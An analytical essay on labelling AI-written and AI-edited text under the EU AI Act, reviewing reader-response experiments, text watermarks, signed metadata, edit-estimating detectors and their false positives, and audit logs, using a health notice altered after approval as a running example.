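A defender of the exemption could reply that lawmakers were mainly worried about deception and misinformation, and required labels only where the risk seemed highest. The same introduction does refer specifically to the risks of text published without human review. That makes the law coherent, but it also means the law doesn't protect, for its own sake, readers' interest in knowing where a text came from.

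An editor who reviews an AI draft and rewrites most of it becomes one of its authors, which is presumably why a McClatchy executive suggested that substantially reworked drafts might not need an AI label. But reviewers often change little, as in the abstract-editing experiment, so most of the wording in a reviewed text may still be the model's.

On the other side, supporters of the exemption can argue:

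1. Readers mainly need to know that somebody competent has checked a text and answers for it.
2. Human review and editorial responsibility give them this, whatever tool produced the draft.
3. If publishers had to label every text that involved AI, labels would be everywhere and would tell readers nothing.
4. The law should therefore require a label only where nobody has checked the text or nobody answers for it.

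The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that review works. The exemption makes good sense when reviewers check a text as carefully as the European Commission asks, but if they miss most errors, readers lose the warning and get little in return. Readers also can't tell which has happened, because an unlabelled text might have been reviewed thoroughly, reviewed poorly, or produced without AI.

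Taking responsibility for a text also protects readers less than it seems to, because publishers are probably liable with or without a label. If so, the only protection the exemption adds is the review. Brachetti-Truskawa's guide, as summarised by PPC Land, instead describes the exemption as a trade in which a publisher that claims it accepts full liability for errors and can't blame the AI, while a publisher that uses the label leaves liability with the AI system. This seems doubtful, because an AI system can't pay damages and the code states that labelling doesn't exempt anyone from other laws. A newspaper that defames someone in an AI-written article would be unwise to rely on the label as its defence.

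The point about labelling everything is stronger, as a made-up example shows. A website publishes 1,000 AI-written texts a month. People review 950 of them, and 2% of those still contain a serious error, compared with 10% of the 50 unreviewed texts. If only the unreviewed texts are labelled, a labelled text has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. If all 1,000 have the same label, the chance is 2.4%, because 24 of them contain one. The label is then almost useless as a warning, but every reader knows that a model wrote the text.

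So "labelling everything informs no one" holds only for readers who want to know how far to trust a text, since a label can still tell them where it came from. A single icon can't convey both. In a submission on the code, researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, said the proposed label was mainly a warning and didn't explain how AI had been used. They also cautioned that too much information can lead people to ignore warnings altogether.

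A short label could state both that AI wrote the text and whether anyone checked it, such as "AI-written, checked by an editor" or "AI-written, not checked". Some newsrooms already do something like this. Gannett's label on its AI-written "key points" for USA Today said a journalist had reviewed them. Such labels would make the third premise much weaker, because readers could still tell checked texts from unchecked ones. They would be less useful if publishers also had to label every article that had been through an AI spelling checker, so a labelling duty would still need to exempt minor changes.

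Another argument for the exemption is that it gives publishers an incentive to review text. Publishers that think a label will put readers off can avoid it by paying for a proper review. If the label were compulsory either way, some might skip the review to save money. New York's bill, as introduced, would deal with this by making the review compulsory too. However, the exemption rewards anything that counts as a review, and because the code doesn't require a record of each one, a publisher that wants to avoid the label may be tempted to settle for a quick sign-off.

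If a text hasn't changed since it was reviewed, whether to tell readers that a model wrote it depends on the kind of text. There is a good case for telling them about a column, even if an editor checked every line, and a much weaker case for insisting on it for a health notice that a medical officer has compared with the official advice. Once software has cut the notice's condition about fever, concerns about origin and responsibility both favour telling readers. Anyone concerned with origin will want to know that software chose the final wording, and the officer's approval no longer settles who is responsible, because the officer approved a different notice.

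## How readers respond to labels

A label on the shortened health notice can help readers only if they see it and draw a sensible conclusion from it. It might affect whether they notice that AI was involved, whether they understand how the text was made, how much they trust the text and its publisher, and whether the text persuades them.

A label can change some of these five outcomes without changing the others. Someone who reads the phone version might see the letters "AI", wrongly conclude that no doctor looked at the notice, doubt its advice, think better of the agency for being open, and still go back to work on the fifth day. Researchers would then find that the label had an effect if they measured only trust in the text, but no effect if they measured only what people did.

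### Readers rarely notice AI edits unaided

Without a label, most readers can't tell that a model has edited a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users four unlabelled posts each. One was a human-written post from before 2020, and the other three were posts from the same period that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a small open model, had altered. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. They expected readers to rate the altered posts as more trustworthy and more transparent.

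In the experiment, readers rated altered and unaltered posts almost the same. On a five-point scale, the altered posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125) and 0.013 points higher for transparency. An average effect of more than about an eighth of a point is therefore unlikely.

When then asked who had written each post, participants recognised 67.3% of the human posts as human but only 43.0% of the altered posts as AI-altered. They called altered posts human about as often as they called them AI (275 times against 276). Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to recognise.

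One of the four prompts asked the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated the resulting posts about 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the model had only been asked to refine, although no human author had supplied or checked the new idea. If software adds a sensible-sounding sentence to an approved notice, the publisher shouldn't count on readers to object.

This null result concerns the effect of AI editing itself, which readers mostly didn't see. The posts had no labels, so the result isn't evidence of what effect a label would have had.

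### Persuasion and trust

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that the message came from "an expert AI model", some that it came from a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about its author. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

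| Label | Rise in support | Rated accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert AI model** | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| **Human policy expert** | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| **None** | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between labels was significant. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise in support by 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed no more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect. Participants in the AI-label group noticed the label, since they had to pick which "AI model" they wanted to hear from, and 94.6% of them believed it.

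The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more credible, though. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people had firm views. A plain "AI-generated" label on a message about abortion might have a different effect.

Some earlier studies did find that AI labels lowered readers' ratings. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people may call an argument unpersuasive and still be swayed by it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured participants' views before and after reading. In another study the survey cites, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use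 it.

An AI label can also lower trust in a text without lowering readers' ratings of its accuracy or fairness. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, found this with real AI-generated news articles. Listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust. Other experiments did find that labels lowered perceived accuracy. One of them, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), used a representative sample of British adults but found few broader effects.

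The evidence is more consistent on whether people trust someone who used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people had less trust in supervisors, subordinates, professors and others who disclosed using AI for a task. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust also fell, but by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

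According to the researchers' account for the University of Arizona, trust falls further if others expose the AI use than if the writer discloses it. A medical officer who hides a model's part in the notice therefore risks a greater loss of trust, and the risk grows with the number of people at the agency who know.

### Patients who get an AI-drafted reply

In medicine, disclosure has a small effect. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Participants read imaginary exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a possible cancer. Doctors or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, and a statement attributed it to a human, to AI or to nobody. The statement was sometimes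 false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from that of the label.

The AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for patients felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a human label. With the AI label, 78% of patients were satisfied, compared with 81% with no label and 82% with the human label. So the AI's text raised satisfaction more than the AI label lowered it. The seriousness of the topic made no significant difference.

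The topic may matter more on social media. Copenhagen Business School reports that an AI label reduced engagement much more for emotional posts, such as an influencer's post about a sunset, than for informative ones. This fits the idea that readers care more about who wrote a letter of condolence than about who wrote a public notice.

### "Generated", "assisted" and "edited"

All these experiments compare an AI label with a human label or no label, but publishers often have to describe text produced partly by AI. Readers do respond to how AI's role is described, at least when they see a single label. *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), an experiment with 415 people, compared texts described as AI-"influenced", AI-"assisted" and AI-"generated". Readers found "influenced" text the most credible and "generated" text the least. The wording did not affect how credible they found the source,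 which depended on whether it was a news agency or a blog.

Readers may rank these words sensibly without knowing what they mean. "Influenced" could describe anything from a reporter who asked a chatbot for ideas to one who copied its structure. "Generated" seems to suggest more automation than publishers often intend. The technology site The Decoder reports that Altay and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, ran two experiments on headlines with nearly 2,000 people. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, even when a human had written them. The researchers attribute this to readers assuming that AI wrote the whole article without supervision. Labelling a heavily revised draft "AI-generated" is therefore likely to make readers overestimate AI's role.

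In a small experiment in Amsterdam, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*) had 34 people read short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone started with four articles that had no disclosure of AI use. In the next two sessions, 16 people saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones.

The one-line label for heavy AI use read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The one for light use said that a tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed labels listed what the AI had done, stated that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

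| Outcome | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in political articles (3–15)** | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| **Trust in lifestyle articles (3–15)** | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| **Trust in the outlet (3–15)** | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| **Articles whose source readers checked** | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| **Would subscribe** | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure did not measurably lower trust. The detailed disclosure lowered it for lifestyle articles but not for political ones, where one might expect more suspicion. The larger of the two differences in trust for lifestyle articles has the higher published p-value, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Readers checked sources more often when they saw a disclosure, but in interviews they attributed this more often to curiosity than to distrust.

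Whether AI had edited or written the article hardly affected trust scores. It may have had more effect on subscriptions, though the difference was only two people in each disclosure group. Of the 18 people who saw detailed disclosures, six would subscribe after reading the lightly edited articles and four after reading the largely AI-written ones. Among the 16 who saw one-line disclosures, the numbers were eight and six.

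These readers could therefore tell "edited" from "largely generated", but they gave the difference little weight when they judged an article. Some also found the "extra layer" hard to interpret, and one participant wondered what their mother would make of it. I don't expect most readers of the health notice to find "AI-modified" any easier to interpret, because it could mean that the AI corrected a typo or left out a condition.

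### Whether mentioning human review restores trust

The label "written by AI, checked by an editor" may not solve the problem for publishers, even though readers seem to object mainly to unsupervised AI. In the Amsterdam experiment, both detailed disclosures mentioned human review, and they did worse than a one-line disclosure that left it out.

But the detailed disclosures were also longer than the short ones, gave an address for reporting errors, and used phrases such as "responsible innovation" that may sound like public relations. The detailed disclosure for light use also described more use of AI, listing "content structuring, language refinement, and fact-check suggestions", whereas the short version mentioned only an extra layer of editing. Any of these differences could have lowered trust even if the mention of a reviewer raised it.

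In the interviews, participants valued the assurance that a person had approved the article, and some missed it in the single-line disclosure. Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure and 11 the single line. So most wanted information that seemed to make them trust the article less. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, treats this as a failure of design, but we would also expect it from people who would rather know the truth than feel reassured.

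Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of framing the disclosure of AI use, and none prevented the loss of trust. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, or whether people already knew about the AI use. But their experiments mostly concern what people think of a colleague or professor. Someone reading a health notice may care less about the officer's effort than about whether somebody competent checked the advice.

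Patients in the Duke study ranked five disclosure statements. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Patients may like this statement because it names the doctor as the author. If Dr. T. only read a model's draft and pressed "send", the statement is close to false. A publisher that chooses the most popular label could be choosing the one that reveals least about the AI's role.

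None of these experiments isolates the mention of human review. A proper test would show the same notice with "AI wrote this notice" to one group and "AI wrote this notice and a doctor checked it" to another. It would need to be large. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a difference of 0.13 points with 80% power takes this many people in each group:

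> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.13² ≈ 930

The Amsterdam groups had 16 and 18.

Even if such a label restored trust, readers could not tell from its wording whether the review had taken place. In the Amsterdam experiment, the largely AI-written articles carried a label stating that human editors had reviewed the final version. The researchers had used ChatGPT's text without editing it, apart from deleting a paragraph where an article was too long. Given how many errors the doctors in the Biro experiment missed, a label that raises trust could also lead readers to trust the text too much.

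### Short labels with more detail behind them

Participants in Amsterdam suggested other designs, which Prajod has turned into mock-ups. The most common idea was a short label with an icon that opens the details. Eight of the 11 people who preferred a one-line label proposed something similar. Others suggested a general statement about how the outlet uses AI, a seal for responsible use, a "no AI used" label, or highlighting key steps.

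An icon that opens the details would suit the health agency. The visible text could say "AI shortened this notice", and tapping the icon could show the approved version with the removed words marked. The important fact has to be in the visible text because many people will never tap.

Another suggestion was a bar showing the proportion of AI work, such as 70% human and 30% AI. This would describe changes after approval poorly, because cutting the fever condition removes so few words that the bar would show only a sliver of AI, making the most dangerous change look trivial.

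*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found, in an experiment with 105 participants, that more detailed labels on AI-generated images seemed more transparent and didn't reduce engagement. Images differ from text in that a viewer can take in the picture without reading the label.

User tests of the EU icons favoured the versions with an extra word, but the published results provide little evidence about how readers respond to labels. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports the results in one sentence, without the sample size, effect sizes or definitions of the measures. Publishers can't tell from it whether readers understand "modified" correctly or whether the label changes how much they trust the text.

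### Readers may assume that unlabelled text is human

Labels may also affect how people read unlabelled text. Readers may assume that a text has a human author unless told otherwise, and a separate claim is that seeing labels on some texts strengthens this assumption about the rest.

There is fair evidence that readers assume a human author when text has no label. Patients at Duke were about equally satisfied with a human label and with no label, which Cavalier and colleagues take as a sign of this assumption. The LinkedIn readers leaned towards "human" when they had to guess. But not everyone makes the assumption. Among the people who saw no label in the persuasion experiment, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

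The best evidence for the second claim comes from posts with images. CISPA, a German research centre for cybersecurity, reports that participants relied heavily on whether a post had an AI label. They were more likely to believe unlabelled posts, even false ones, and to doubt true posts that had a label. The main study had 1,342 participants, according to CASA, a research cluster in Bochum. People may treat text differently, because a photograph seems to be stronger proof than a sentence that something happened.

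If the effect carries over to text, EU law makes it more of a problem, because reviewed AI text needs no label. On the invented website with 950 reviewed and 50 unreviewed AI texts, a reader who takes "no label" to mean "human-written" is wrong about all 950 unlabelled texts. If the publisher follows the rules, the correct interpretation is "somebody checked this". The publisher could encourage that interpretation by explaining its policy, though readers would have to find the explanation.

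### Readers may stop noticing labels

Some readers miss even a prominent label. Prajod and colleagues put disclosures at the top of articles and told their 40 participants to read the disclosures. Six still said afterwards that they had overlooked or skipped the disclosure in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The trust figures therefore cover only people who noticed the labels. The average effect is probably smaller on a real website, where nobody tells readers to look.

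Readers seem to pay little attention to credits and labels on news pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photo or an AI image, with and without a credit or label. Many couldn't correctly recall afterwards where the picture came from, and demand for the outlet's newsletter varied little between versions.

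To show that frequent labels make people stop looking, researchers would have to follow the same readers over time. Showing that people miss labels isn't enough. In a blog post, *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, the designer Szczesna (2026) mentions a study in which the effect of AI labels on sharing had dropped considerably after 18 days. The post doesn't name the study, and people may have kept noticing the labels but stopped caring. In Amsterdam, some participants compared long disclosures to cookie notices, which they accept without reading. It is plausible that they would learn to ignore such disclosures too, but the evidence is only their own description of their habits.

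Labels could also lose their effect if they no longer distinguish one text from another. Joos and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. People trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less when they thought they were looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles, but not when they thought AI had written every profile.

Prajod warns that long disclosures could become a kind of *dark pattern*, a design that works against the people who use it. Readers would scroll past the text but still think the outlet is transparent. Half of the Amsterdam participants said they would think better of outlets that disclose AI use, so publishers could benefit from a label that readers skip. No experiment has tested whether this happens.

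### When lower trust is justified

Many of these researchers describe lost trust as a problem. Concluding that labels are harmful because they lower trust assumes that readers' trust was about right before. If readers trusted the text too much, the label may have corrected a mistake.

On the same invented website, 10% of unreviewed texts contain a serious error, compared with 2% of reviewed ones. Suppose a reader can check a text by phoning the agency for five minutes, and would lose 100 minutes by acting on an error. Checking an unreviewed text would save an average of ten minutes, which is more than the call takes, but checking a reviewed one would save only two. Without labels, the reader can't tell which texts were reviewed, and the average error rate of 2.4% is too low to make checking worthwhile. A label that makes the reader suspicious of the 50 unreviewed texts therefore leaves them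 better off, even though a survey would record that suspicion as a loss of trust.

A label can also reduce trust too much. Readers who come to believe that half of the unreviewed texts are wrong may ignore sound advice. This matters most when there is no time to check. For example, someone who distrusts a correct machine translation of a tornado warning because of its label could die waiting for a better one.

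Most of the experiments can't show which of these happens, because they change only the label and keep the text the same. This is the right way to isolate the label's effect, but it means that a difference in trust can't be justified by a difference in quality. Outside the laboratory, a label may be good evidence about quality. The Duke researchers had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so patients who rated them lower because of the label weren't responding to any error. But the patients couldn't have known that the replies had been checked, and they might have been right to be wary of an unchecked model.

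To find out whether labels help readers judge a text's accuracy, researchers have to vary both the label and the accuracy. Altay and Gilardi did this with headlines and found that the label reduced belief in both true and false ones. Trusting labelled text less is reasonable if it is less reliable on average, but it doesn't help readers tell which headlines are false.

Lin and Zhang (2026) got a much stranger result in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They showed 433 people in China eight social media posts on food safety and disease, all written by GPT-4. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red line at the top that said "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The table, calculated from their statistical model, gives average credibility on a five-point scale, relative to an accurate,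 labelled post.

| | No label | Label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate post** | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| **False post** | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| **Advantage of accurate over false** | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

Readers found accurate posts clearly more credible than false ones when the posts had no label, but this difference disappeared when the posts were labelled. If this is right, the label left readers unable to tell good advice from bad, rather than just raising or lowering their trust.

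Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, and as cold, which makes careful explanations less believable. The wording may also have contributed, since "was detected" could suggest that a platform had examined the post and let it through. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it. The effect on false posts is several times larger than any effect of a label in the Duke study, and it is based on only four false posts. It also conflicts with the headline experiments and with the German study, in which labels made people less likely to believe false posts with AI images. However, participants in the German study also became worse overall at telling true from false.

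Lin and Zhang propose adding a second warning that nobody has independently verified the information, but they haven't tested it. On the phone version of the health notice, the agency could be more specific: "AI shortened this notice and left out a condition. Read the full version before you go back to work." However, an agency that knows a condition is missing should restore it. More often, the agency knows only that nobody has checked the cut. It could still link to the approved version and explain why that matters.

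The agency could test such a label by showing some people an accurate short version and others a version that omits the fever condition, with or without the label, and asking what they would do on the sixth day with a temperature of 38.5 °C. Asking how much they trust the label would be a poor test. A good label would lead more people to stay home when the condition is missing, but would not keep home those who have recovered.

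## Marks, detectors and records that show what a model changed

Readers can't tell by reading a text whether a label such as "AI shortened this notice" is true, or what happened to an unlabelled text before it reached them. The same is true of a regulator investigating a complaint, or a medical officer who doesn't recognise the words above their own name. All of them can look for a hidden mark that the model left, run a detector that judges the text by its style, or ask for the publisher's records.

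### How a watermark gets into a text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the text contains the words that the key would have led the model to choose.

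Suppose a text contains 40 such choices, each between two equally good words. If a person wrote it, about 20 will match the key by luck, whereas all 40 will match if the watermarked model wrote it. All 40 would match by luck in only about one in a trillion texts. Real choices are rarely this even, so a detector gets less information from each one and needs a longer text.

Some other watermarks work by favouring certain words. United Nations University explains that a key can select a "green list" of tokens, which the model chooses more often than it otherwise would. If half of all tokens are green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000. The university guessed that Claude's watermark worked like this. Anthropic later said that the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text,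 which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and that it changes the source of the randomness without making the model favour particular words.

Critics of the EU's rules have argued that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini models' answers and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up to watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

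### What a watermark can prove

Ordinary editing weakens a watermark gradually. If a colleague reworks the text and disturbs 20 of the 40 choices, about ten of those will still match by chance, leaving about 30 matches. About one in 900 human-written texts would have 30 or more matches by chance. A result at that threshold would be poor grounds for an accusation, because checking 100,000 human-written texts would wrongly flag about 110 of them. Changing one word can also disturb the next few choices, since the check on each word depends on the words before it. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a rewrite of every word to remove it.

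The mark is also weak where the model had few choices. A factual sentence may allow only one right word, and a model that proofreads a text changes only a handful of words. In a translation, however, the model chooses every word, so the Spanish version of the health notice could carry a strong watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press officers that a release they wrote themselves could carry an AI mark because they used Claude to tidy or translate it.

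The fever change shows a more serious limit. A model drafted the health notice, so the notice may have had a watermark before the medical officer saw it. When software later deletes "if they have no fever", it adds no words and leaves nearly all of the watermark intact. A detector would give almost the same result for the version the officer approved and the altered one. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A watermark also contains no information about who used the model.

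If a detector finds no watermark, a model may still have written the text. The text may be too short, someone may have edited it heavily, or it may come from another company's model, which has a different key.

### Signed metadata

A note attached to a file can hold more information than a watermark. Under the European Commission's code, providers attach a signed, time-stamped note recording whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The provider's software typically computes a *hash* of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the content has changed since it was signed.

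The code doesn't name a technology for this, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, thinks only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software already use.

The code also encourages, but does not require, providers to include the name of the AI system, the model version, the time and the type of operation. A note reading "shortened by model X at 10.52" would be far more useful to the medical officer than a watermark. But the code recommends combining several operations by one system into a single marker, so if the software corrected a typo, changed a heading and cut the condition, the file might not show them as separate steps.

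The note is also easily lost because it is stored in the file, not in the words. When someone copies a paragraph from a PDF into an email, the metadata isn't copied. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can also remove the note. A watermark survives copying because it is in the words themselves.

### What the EU code requires from providers

The code's requirements depend on whether a text comes in a file that can hold metadata. They apply only where the AI Act requires a mark, so they don't cover standard editing.

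| Type of text | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document** | Required | Required, unless the text is very short |
| **Plain text of more than 200 tokens** | Not possible | Required |
| **Plain text of fewer than 200 tokens** | Not possible | Not required |

Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 words. A 200-word version of the health notice would be long enough to need a watermark, but a phone alert containing only the sentence about returning to work would not. The software is also most likely to cut a condition from the alert.

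The table doesn't clearly classify web pages. According to Orrick, the code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of text in a container and "text shown on a website" as an example of plain text. But most text on websites reaches readers as HTML. A provider could reasonably argue that a model's answer is plain text until the agency's software puts it on a web page.

Providers who sign the code must offer a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge. For plain text, they may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because weak results could mislead other people. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes its detector as in private preview for such groups and some companies that have to check their own output. So the health agency might get access, and a journalist investigating it probably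 could, but a patient couldn't. Orrick notes that the code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making different providers' detection tools work together.

The duty to mark text applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Diritto Bancario (2026), an Italian publication on banking law, notes that this grace period covered only the providers' duty to add machine-readable marks, not publishers' duty to label their texts. A text that an older system wrote in October 2026 could therefore need a visible label but lawfully have no machine-readable mark.

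Anthropic's list of marked models goes back to Claude Opus 3, but for six of the older models the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how random the output is. A publisher might well do that to get more consistent output.

### Detectors that estimate how much AI changed

If a text has no detectable mark, some tools can still look for signs of AI in the writing itself. The European Commission's code calls these tools "forensic" detectors. When the drafters finished the code in June 2026, they didn't consider the tools mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so providers can offer them only as an extra.

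Older detectors sort texts into human and AI-generated, which is of little use when a person wrote a text and a model edited it. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, describe a detector from September 2026 that estimates, for each word, whether AI edited it and how big the edit was. From these estimates it calculates two figures for the whole text. The *scope*, Q, is the proportion of words that AI affected. The *intensity*, M, is the average size of the edits to those words, from 0 to 1. Their product is the overall magnitude:

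> S = Q × M

Suppose a model lightly rewords 40 words of a 200-word notice, with an average intensity of 0.25. Then Q is 0.2, and S is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the model instead inserts ten new words, each with an intensity of 1, Q is 0.05 and S is again 0.05. A detector that reports only S gives both edits the same score, although the second could add a claim that nobody approved.

To train MixDetect, the researchers compared human-written texts with AI-edited versions of them. Words kept from the original counted as unedited. A replacement word got a higher edit intensity the less it resembled the original word in context, and an inserted word got the maximum. The trained detector needs only the final text.

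Deleted words got no score because they have no position in the final text. If the medical officer had written the notice and software had then cut the fever condition, every remaining word would be the officer's own. Q and S would both be zero, so the correct result under the detector's definition would be that AI had changed nothing.

MixDetect does fairly well on edits that leave words in the text. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, it scores the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. It is less good at judging the size of an edit, since its estimates for replaced words correlate at only 0.384 with the reference values. When it sorts whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, its *macro-F1* is 0.916 out of a possible 1. Macro-F1 is the average of a score for each class, which is higher when the detector finds more of the texts that belong in that class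 and lower when it puts others there.

EditLens, which Thai and colleagues published earlier in 2026, gives each text a single score for the degree of AI editing. Its scores correlate with MixDetect's overall magnitude at 0.913 or 0.939, depending on how the researchers trained MixDetect. MixDetect learned from EditLens's training data, and the comparison used texts from the same collection, so this agreement is weaker support for MixDetect than it would be with independent data. On a different dataset, where models had polished texts to various requested degrees, the correlation with the requested degree was 0.578 for MixDetect's scores and 0.470 for EditLens's. These correlations may be below 1 partly because models edited more or less than they were asked to.

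EditLens did much worse on the 16 sets of human and AI texts tested in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Given one human text and one AI text, it ranked the AI text as more AI-like between 31% and 75% of the time, depending on the set. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers were presenting a rival method, and the test was hard because some texts included deliberate attempts to fool detectors. Still, a publisher shouldn't assume that a good published score will hold for its own texts.

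### False positives on human writing

A detector that wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated can ruin the writer's reputation, and ordinary human editing can affect the risk. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each before and after professional editing. The table shows how often five of the 13 detectors they tested wrongly flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when AI played little or no part in such writing.

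| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| **Log-rank** | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| **RoBERTa** | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| **Fast-DetectGPT** | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| **MAGE** | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| **Binoculars** | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After the same human edits, Fast-DetectGPT rated the text as more likely to be AI-generated, while MAGE rated it as less likely. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions. Heavier editing tended to go with bigger changes in score. These detectors evidently respond to style as well as to origin.

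The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the authors. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show that non-native writers fare worse, though Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found this. They also used each detector's standard settings. A detector that flags every manuscript may just have its threshold set wrong, but a writer whose employer relies on it would still be flagged. The 13 detectors didn't include EditLens or MixDetect.

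### A disputed newspaper essay

The New York Times published an opinion essay on 25 November 2026 that readers soon alleged was largely AI-written. They posted results from Pangram, a commercial detector, which classed over 70% of the text as probably AI-generated. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, ran the essay through Pangram and got the same result. The essayist denies using AI to write it, and says that it went through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors and that the only automatic help was an occasional spelling or grammar suggestion in email or word-processing software.

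Pangram classified several of the author's other pieces from 2026 as more than 90% AI-generated, but pieces from the 2010s as entirely human. That makes it harder to argue that the detector is simply misclassifying the way this person has always written. The author replies that their style has changed a great deal and that many editors have helped to shape it. Dupré notes that independent testers have found Pangram the most accurate of the leading detectors, though it can still be wrong. Park and colleagues found that human editing changes some detectors' scores, but they didn't test Pangram.

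The 70% figure is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, not the probability that the author used AI. Even if it were correct, it wouldn't show who had used a model, or whether the model had supplied the argument or only smoothed the sentences. The Times forbids contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up" or "rephrase" their work, so either use would matter to the newspaper, but readers might judge them very differently. The score also doesn't show whether an editor read and accepted the final wording. The Times didn't respond to Dupré's request for comment.

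The author asked whether writers must now document how they work in case they have to defend themselves. Saved drafts would help, since they could show how an argument developed over several days and which sentences changed during editing. They wouldn't be conclusive, because someone could copy out a model's text by hand and save that as a draft.

### A log of changes after approval

A publisher is in a better position than a writer accused after the fact, because it can make its own systems record each step as it happens. For every text, the log needs the approved version, who approved it and when, each later change, the system that made the change, the result of any automatic test, and the version that readers saw. An entry for the fever change might look like this:

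| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Approved version** | Version 1, full text stored; includes "Most people can return to work after five days if they have no fever." |
| **Approved by** | Dr X, medical officer |
| **Time of approval** | 12 October 2026, 10.42 |
| **Change after approval** | Deleted "if they have no fever" at 10.52 |
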